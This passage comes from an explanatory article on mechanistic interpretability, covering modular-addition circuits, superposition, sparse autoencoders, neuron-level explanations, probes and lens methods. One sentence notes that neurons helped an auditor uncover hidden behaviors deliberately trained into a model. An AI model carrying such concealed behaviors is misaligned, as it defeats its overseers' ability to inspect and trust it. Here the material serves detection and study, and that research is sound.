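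Unlike the Clock, the Pizza gives a weak score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 9 and 3, for example, is the exact center, where there is no direction to read. In general, the Pizza's score equals the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for such pairs.

The researchers used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They trained a standard one-layer transformer and a version in which attention always gave both numbers equal weight. Both learned circular embeddings, so the researchers could not identify the algorithm from the embeddings alone. In the version with fixed attention, the logits for correct answers depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in this network's logits, and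 the Clock formula for 75%. The standard transformer matched the Clock. The networks probably differed because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which ordinary attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily calculate.

Whether these count as two algorithms depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies together narrow the possibilities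 to one. This account covers more networks, but predicting what happens to opposite pairs still requires knowing which version a network uses.

### Why training finds the circle

These findings concern which algorithm the model runs. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, call this the reverse question. They study the forward question of why training on modular addition leads to waves.

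Their answer starts from the training data. If the first number is fixed at 5, every second number y goes with the answer y + 5, so the answers are the second numbers shifted by five places. Shifting a wave changes its starting point but not its frequency. Early in training, therefore, each frequency in a neuron develops almost independently of the others. Let u, v and w stand for the strength and phase of one frequency in the neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. Then

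rate of change of u ≈ C w v̄ − λ u,

where C is a constant, the bar reverses the phase of v, and λ is the weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero. Similar equations hold for v and w. Each of the three grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a frequency that starts out slightly ahead quickly outgrows the rest. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also found that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner depends on its initial size and alignment. Chance therefore decides which frequencies a network ends up with.

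Weight decay eliminates frequencies that grow too slowly. Wang and colleagues trained networks on data in which 10% of the answers were random. Without weight decay, a network memorized all the answers, including the random ones, and got none of the unseen pairs right. With weight decay set to 0.0005, it learned to add and ignored the random answers. At 0.001, it failed to learn. The equations assume a two-layer network with small initial weights, so they are not a general theory of training.

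### Measuring an explanation by a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring how good an explanation is by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. A good explanation should permit a short proof with a tight bound, meaning the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true one.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A model's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The researchers then compared proofs that relied on this simple explanation to different degrees.

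| Proof | Calculation steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its separate paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Running the model on every input gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding of how the model works. The shorter proofs lose some accuracy because the explanation they rely on is only approximately true, and they must allow for the worst case in everything it leaves out. Proofs of similar length tended to give tighter bounds for models where the description of the attention head was more accurate.

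But assuming the worst can make a proof's guarantee worthless. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying each matrix adds a small error. In the real model, these errors mostly don't build up. A proof that can't show why must assume that they do, which makes the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small.

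Later work has made some progress. Yip and colleagues filled the gap in the explanation of the Pizza algorithm's feed-forward network. Each neuron in effect calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area that gives the right score. This explanation let them bound the network's error without testing every input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive proofs automatically, using a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to guarantee that a finding about one input still holds when the input's vectors are slightly altered, but it does not cover changes to the words.

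The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has an even stricter test. Researchers must estimate a model's accuracy from its structure, at least as precisely as they could by using the same computing time to run it on random inputs. In 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models. The largest one it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, but could not use this to estimate the model's accuracy precisely enough to pass the test. The modular-addition network has about 500 times as many weights as this model, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

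### Why this is harder for a large language model

A model's size still makes it harder to explain. GPT-3 has nearly 800,000 times as many weights as the modular-addition network, and approximation errors can build up across its 96 layers. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to explain a network with one circuit, and they note that larger models use bigger circuits and many more of them.

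The tasks are also open-ended. Modular addition has 12,769 possible questions, each with one correct answer, so researchers can check an explanation on all of them. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, and nobody has one for a helpful reply or a good summary.

Researchers also had an advantage with modular addition because they knew exactly what the network was calculating, and the mathematics of waves was already well developed. Once they saw regular waves in the weights, they could recognize what the waves were for. For most of what a chatbot does, such as writing a letter of condolence, researchers have no textbook algorithm to look for. Sharkey and colleagues add that a network may use concepts people don't have, and that this may be true of models that predict the shapes of proteins, a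 task people can't do themselves.

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. In the modular-addition network, the five frequencies were natural parts. In a large language model, researchers have to find suitable parts first. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that single neurons or attention heads are suitable, because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

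## Are concepts stored in single neurons or spread across many?

The best-known evidence that concepts are not stored in single neurons comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Someone who knows that this neuron fired still knows little about what the model found in the picture. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are a network's most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field began looking for other units.

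In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. If they are right, researchers can study neurons directly and don't have to translate the model into different parts first, a step whose mistakes carry over into the explanation.

### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A language model seems to need many more concepts than it could represent by giving each one its own neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits in the extra concepts by giving them overlapping directions.

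Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to store three features, "cat", "car" and "tree". It can place them 120° apart:

cat = (1, 0),  car = (−0.5, 0.87),  tree = (−0.5, −0.87).

The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If a picture contains only a cat, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the result is exactly right. If the picture contains a cat and a car, the activation is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5 for "cat", 0.5 for "car" and −1 for "tree", so both objects register at only half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture. Researchers call these errors interference.

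The scheme works only if the features rarely occur together. If the features occur independently and each appears in 1% of pictures, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of pictures, compared with 50% if each appears in half of the pictures.

If we treat the two numbers as two neurons, the first is positive for cats and negative for cars and trees, while the second is positive for cars and negative for trees. Each neuron looks polysemantic, although the model has three well-defined features.

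Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. In GPT-3's residual stream of 12,288 numbers, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.009, so the stream could hold many more than 12,288 features with little overlap. The small errors from these overlaps still add up, although random errors partly cancel. With 100 features active at once, the typical error in a reading would be about 0.09, which is ten times as large rather than 100 times.

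Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular to each other but lie at an angle to the neurons. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) don't interfere with each other, yet each neuron responds to both. Rotating the axes by 45° would align each axis with one feature.

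### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to find the directions before they can study the features. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns from a large number of activations recorded inside the language model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a list f of feature activations:

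f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc).

The list is usually several times longer than x, and most of its entries should be zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Without it, the SAE could rebuild every vector from hundreds of small contributions that mean nothing on their own. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

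In the cat, car and tree example, the ideal dictionary would contain just the three directions, but the sparsity penalty can favor a different one. To rebuild (0.5, 0.87), the vector for a cat and a car together, the SAE needs both features at full strength, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A fourth dictionary entry pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would rebuild the vector just as well with a penalty of only λ. If cats and cars often appear together in the training data, the penalty can push the SAE to learn a "cat with car" feature that the model itself doesn't have.

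The dictionary therefore depends partly on the data and on how many entries the researchers allow. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares the size of the dictionary to a resolution knob, because a small dictionary gives a coarse view of the model and a large one shows finer distinctions.

Training an SAE produces features that have numbers but no names. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and have a person or another language model describe what those passages have in common. They can test the label by giving a model only the description and having it predict where the feature will activate in new text. They can also activate the feature artificially and check whether the output changes as the label suggests. Anthropic reported that doing this changed the model's behavior in predictable ways, though later work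 found that SAE results can be misleading.

Another weakness is that the rebuilt vector leaves out part of the original. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, replied that this seemed true but that such conversions into computing power are hard to do well, and added, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality." The estimate concerns the SAEs of 2024, but any approximate dictionary has the same general problem, because its labels cover only the part of the vector that it can rebuild.

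A transcoder has the same two halves but a different target. An SAE takes in x and tries to return x. A transcoder takes in the vector that enters a feed-forward network and tries to return what the network would add to the stream:

SAE: x̂ ≈ x  transcoder: ŷ ≈ FFN(x).

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the model, while a transcoder is a simpler substitute for a step of the calculation. Much like a neuron, each transcoder feature has one vector that determines when it fires and another that it adds to the stream. Researchers hope that far fewer features than neurons will be active at once, and that each feature will be easier to describe.

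### Going back to the neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the case against neurons rested on an unfair comparison. Earlier studies that compared SAEs with "neurons" had often used the numbers in the feed-forward network's output, after the last matrix has mixed all the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations one step earlier. Because ReLU or Swish acts separately on each activation, but not on each number in the output, training is more likely to line up features with individual neurons than with individual output numbers.

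The researchers tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 neurons. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the two logits, kept the neurons with the highest scores, and replaced all the others with their average activations. They then calculated

faithfulness = (gap with the kept neurons − gap with none) / (gap in the full model − gap with none).

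A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the model's preference by themselves. A second measure, completeness, reverses the test by removing those neurons and keeping the rest. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the remaining neurons can also reproduce the preference.

Using neuron activations instead of outputs made the necessary set of neurons about 100 times smaller. A better scoring method closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that handle an intermediate step in a harder task, such as identifying the state a city is in, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

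Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are parts of the actual model. But the agreement test used only four simple sentence patterns, and although it shows that few neurons matter, it doesn't show that anyone can say what each one does.

### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata addresses that second claim, arguing that the classic examples of polysemantic neurons were mistakes. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made those examples famous.

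高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team examined the cat-and-car neuron with newer tools. Researchers used to study a neuron by having a program adjust an artificial image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained so many animals that bits of fur and whiskers often appeared in these images. Cammarata's team kept the program closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked for the images that suppress it most. The neuron responded to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, suppressed it.

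Cammarata has similarly reinterpreted the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, information about cars seemed to flow into a group of dog neurons and be stored there. Cammarata now thinks those neurons detect whether an object is facing the camera and looks the same on both sides, as both dogs and cars can. Later layers then separate the two. This was the only circuit of its kind in the original paper, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

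Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last things in such a chain can look unrelated even though each step makes sense. Under superposition, by contrast, unrelated things can share a neuron as long as they rarely occur together.

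The two theories make different predictions about what happens when a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. 高 reports that Cammarata reduced a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. All ten neurons were easy to interpret and covered a broader range, whereas superposition predicts that each would combine unrelated features. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle. Cammarata also trained an improved version of the network at sizes differing by up to a factor of 300. The smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

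This is good evidence against superposition in that layer, but it may not apply to everything a language model stores. Curves at neighboring angles blend into each other naturally, while it is less clear which related facts a neuron for one person's date of birth could also represent.

Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's later layers partly to its old design. With newer design features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. AlexNet's design is even older than InceptionV1's, which might explain the conflicting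 results.

In the essay, Cammarata uses preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that can have both counts twice. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

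These two percentages come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much cleaner neurons have become. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the audit, it also appeared to have some unrelated jobs, but in these cases the next word was often "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the words before the neuron fired.

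The *Titanic* example supports Cammarata's case, but it also shows the risk that an imaginative person can find a link between almost any two things. "iy" and "do it yourself" are already quite far apart. A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts something its author hasn't seen.

### Testing the descriptions

In November, Goodfire published such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, which is convenient because strong activations are also the easiest to describe.

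The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons caused them and how they affected later neurons. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had several, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

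Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each one, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways. In one test, a judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague label such as "medicine" would rule out most random passages.

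Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. In the next, harder test, the researchers replaced the missing activations with ones that a model had guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what matters about the strong activations.

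In the third test, new text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is probably the most convincing result, because a description that only fit the known examples would be a poor guide to more extreme ones.

These results all come from one model, but in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of dense (ordinary) models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The number rose sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in the Granite family, whose models differed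 much less in size.

The same post questions how well the 7.8% figure describes the Goodfire model. The model selects some experts for each token, but it also has a shared expert that is always on, which Goodfire's test left untouched. Counting that expert, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. That is still a small share, so the main finding holds in a weaker form.

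Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons only receive a narrow range of inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. Nobody has shown this for the Goodfire model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

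The counts matter more for explaining a response than for the dispute about units. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, the account of a single token would be 286,000 lines long. Many of those neurons would have little to do with a reader's particular question, as the 200 neurons for verb agreement suggest, but someone would still have to find the relevant ones.

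### One effect in unrelated contexts

Most research on polysemantic neurons examines what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what a neuron does after it fires. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

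This is possible because each neuron has a fixed output vector w, and the prompt changes only the size and sign of the multiple of w that the neuron adds. The "John" neuron's activation is negative whenever its SwiGLU gate is open enough for the neuron to have much effect, so it adds a positive multiple of −w, the direction that favors "John". If its activation were −2 for one prompt and −1.5 for the other, it would add −2w and −1.5w, which differ only in length.

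A neuron's output vector w is fixed, but it could still mix unrelated concepts, which would make the neuron's effect hard to interpret. To check, Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which turns a vector into a ranked list of words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers a second old objection to neurons, that each layer might encode meaning differently. The result about unrelated concepts depends on how well the lens reads the vectors, and the lens has known weaknesses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some text positions corrupts the average the lens relies on.

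The third objection was that facts seem to be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they usually are, because making a model get a fact wrong normally requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The answer may therefore be different for concepts than for facts. "John" can have its own neuron, while the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel depends on many.

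A neuron's output can be readable and still explain only part of the response. The "John" neuron's output helps explain how the name got into the response, but not how the model recognized the password program. That recognition depends on the earlier activations that opened the gate, so a researcher still needs to study the neuron's inputs, where it looks polysemantic.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into a model. Because neurons need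 no additional training, they can be useful even where trained methods perform better.

### What critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew strong reactions before the November papers came out. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes several reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that it gives the public an unrealistic impression of a field that understands less than 0.01% of the best models. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the work was not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

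The charge that the essay is a hunch is weaker now that Goodfire has tested descriptions of neurons on new text and Shone and Dunlap, at another company, have reached a compatible result by a different method. The point about the underlying problems still stands, because good descriptions of neurons remove the need to translate the model before studying it but don't show how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that there is also no public evidence that the findings hold for the leading companies' closed models, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

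The two sides may also be partly right about different places in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Superposition is needed much more in the stream. GPT-3, for example, has 384 neurons for every number in its stream, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

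As further evidence, Linsefors notes that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts than neurons in the feed-forward networks. If these networks stored more features than they have neurons, one would expect more parts than neurons.

If Linsefors is right, neurons would be the natural units for describing what a feed-forward network calculates. But the residual stream, which attention heads also read from and write to, has no neurons of its own, so interpreting a vector there would still require an SAE's dictionary or some other method. Even there, the dictionary's entries may not be the model's own concepts. 高 reports that Cammarata found SAE features to be several times as broad as the neurons they were supposed to separate into distinct concepts. 高 also suggests that such features may be artifacts of the method, though this is hard to reconcile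 with the predictable effects that Anthropic got by switching them on.

### When a quantity lies on a curve

Both approaches are meant to describe a model as a long list of separate, labeled items. The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes and questions the strongest version of this view, in which a large enough catalog of features would completely describe the model. The view fits "cat" and "John" well but fits quantities less well, because a quantity's values have an order and distances between them. For instance, the modular-addition network stored numbers as points on circles, and those circles made its method understandable.

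Large language models use curved shapes too. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width. To continue such a text correctly, the model has to start a new line when the next word no longer fits. Its input consists of tokens of different lengths and doesn't include a character count, so the model has to work out how many characters the current line already contains and compare the total with the width of the earlier lines.

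The researchers found that the character count lies on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the residual stream, with neighboring counts close together and distant ones far apart. This is a compromise between two simpler designs. The model could use a single direction and represent the count by the vector's length, but then 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 100 dimensions for 100 counts and would make 41 no closer to 42 than to 90.

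The line width lies on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the dot product of the query and the key is highest when the count is slightly below the width. A high dot product therefore indicates to later layers that the line is nearly full. Other heads do the same with different offsets, and together the heads give a fairly precise estimate of the space left.

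A dictionary of features divides this curve into overlapping pieces. One feature fires when the line has around 30 characters, another when it has around 40, and so on. A list of feature labels leaves out the order of the pieces and the distances between them. The rotation that compares the count with the width acts on the whole curve, so a researcher who studied one feature at a time could label them all correctly and still miss how the model determines when to end the line.

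## What can be read from the vectors between prompt and answer?

Before a model picks its first token, the vector at the last position goes through dozens of layers. Different prompts still seem to end up as different vectors in practice, even though many of the layers' operations discard information. Normalization, for example, gives (3, 5, 7, 9) and (6, 10, 14, 18) the same result.

### Does the whole prompt survive?

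Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last position. In mathematics, "almost surely" means that exceptions are possible but have probability zero, like drawing exactly 0.5 when picking a random number between 0 and 1.

For two fixed prompts s and s′, the proof considers the squared distance between their last vectors,

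h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

where r is the last vector and θ stands for all the model's weights. If the model's operations are smooth enough (real-analytic, in technical terms), h is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The researchers ruled out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, for example with an attention head that copies the first token on which they differ. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of landing in the exceptional set. Training can't move them there either, because its steps can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume. Since the model's maximum text length allows only a finite number of prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

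The theorem assumes random starting weights, a finite number of training steps of limited size, and smooth functions in the feed-forward networks. GELU and Swish qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner at zero. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which could merge two vectors that differ only slightly.

The researchers therefore searched for such collisions in existing models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code, and found none. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart, far above their threshold of one millionth. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the most similar vectors and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For one small Gemma model this gave 343 billion pairs, and none collided. Storing the weights with only 4 bits each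 didn't cause any collisions either.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built SIPIT, a method that recovers the exact prompt. Under the forward-only rule, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, taking about 28 seconds each because it calculates which candidates are most promising. Trying them in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT needs the vectors at every position of a layer. The last vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but the researchers left an efficient way of decoding it to future work.

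*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are invertible only for inputs that are actual text. An arbitrary set of input vectors can give nearly the same output as a text without resembling the text.

Recovering the prompt from the vectors doesn't explain how the model produces its answer. SIPIT runs the model on many candidates and compares the results, which doesn't require understanding what the vectors mean. The theorem holds even for an untrained model with random weights, which can't answer a question about spiders. The answer depends on which information the later layers use and in what form.

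### Information that is present but unused

A linear probe tests whether one particular piece of information is easy to read from a vector. Researchers might collect activations from Spanish and non-Spanish passages and train the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

to give the probability that a passage is in Spanish. They adjust only w and b and leave the language model unchanged. A simpler version skips the training and takes the average activation for Spanish passages minus the average for the others as the direction w.

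A successful probe goes beyond the theorem by showing that the information lies along a single direction, which a neuron could read with one dot product. If a probe fails, the information is probably still there, as Nikolaou and colleagues note, but not in this simple form.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose the vectors in the "web legs" model had a third number, which was 1 after "web" and 0 after "ant", and no later component used it. A probe could identify the animal from this number every time, but changing the number would never change the answer. A probe can also pick up something that accompanies the property, such as the topics of the Spanish passages. Researchers also have to choose the property in advance, so a probe can't reveal a concept nobody thought to look for.

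### Reading a vector as a list of words

A lens scores every token in the vocabulary, so it doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers. In the "web legs" model, it gives "8" a probability of 27% at the start, 40% after the attention head and 65% after the neuron.

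The logit lens depends on earlier layers using the same directions as the last one. It works fairly well in late layers, but in earlier layers the tokens it lists are often meaningless fragments. The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a matrix and an offset for each layer, which researchers train so that the lens's predictions match the model's final output.

This training makes the tuned lens good at predicting the answer but poor at showing how the model reached it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the lenses on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on identifying Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model, which pushed "Mars" down the list. In the earliest layers, it differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of its offset, which is the same for every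 prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

In the same paper, published in July 2026, the Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a change in an earlier vector would affect the model's output. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry measures how strongly one number in the final vector responds to a tiny change in one number in the earlier vector.

The table differs from prompt to prompt, because the layers are nonlinear. The researchers therefore average it:

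J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position t′. Averaging over all such pairs in 1,000 texts keeps the effects that a vector has in many contexts and largely cancels those specific to one text.

The "web legs" model shows how this works. After the attention head, the only remaining step is the neuron. When the neuron fires, it changes the stream from (x, y) to (3x + 2y − 3, y), so the Jacobian has the rows (3, 2) and (0, 1). When it doesn't fire, the stream stays the same, and the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the neuron fires in half of all contexts, the average has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Applying this to the stream after the attention head, (0.80, 1.20), gives

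(2 × 0.80 + 1 × 1.20, 1.20) = (2.80, 1.20).

"8" now ranks first, although the neuron hasn't run yet and the logit lens still ranks "6" first. The probability of 83% is too high, since the model's own figure is 65%. The average only approximates what the neuron does, and it leaves out the constant −3. Researchers therefore rely mainly on how the words rank.

In a full-size model, the complete formula is

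lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. A single matrix, J_ℓ, stands in for all the remaining layers. Without it, the formula is the logit lens.

Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens ranks words by how much the vector raises their chances of appearing now or later in the text. This makes it worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token but better at finding intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts that each required a known concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these concepts more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. It beat both lenses even when the average covered only ten texts.

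### How to swap two concepts

The J-lens also gives every token its own direction in the residual stream, namely the token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers first find the amounts a and b for which a v_spider + b v_ant comes closest to the current vector h. They then exchange the two amounts:

new h = h + (b − a) v_spider + (a − b) v_ant.

If h contains 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 of "ant", the new vector contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of h perpendicular to both directions stays the same. The rest of the forward pass then runs normally, so the researchers can see whether the swap changes the answer to match.

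### From noise to concepts to the next word

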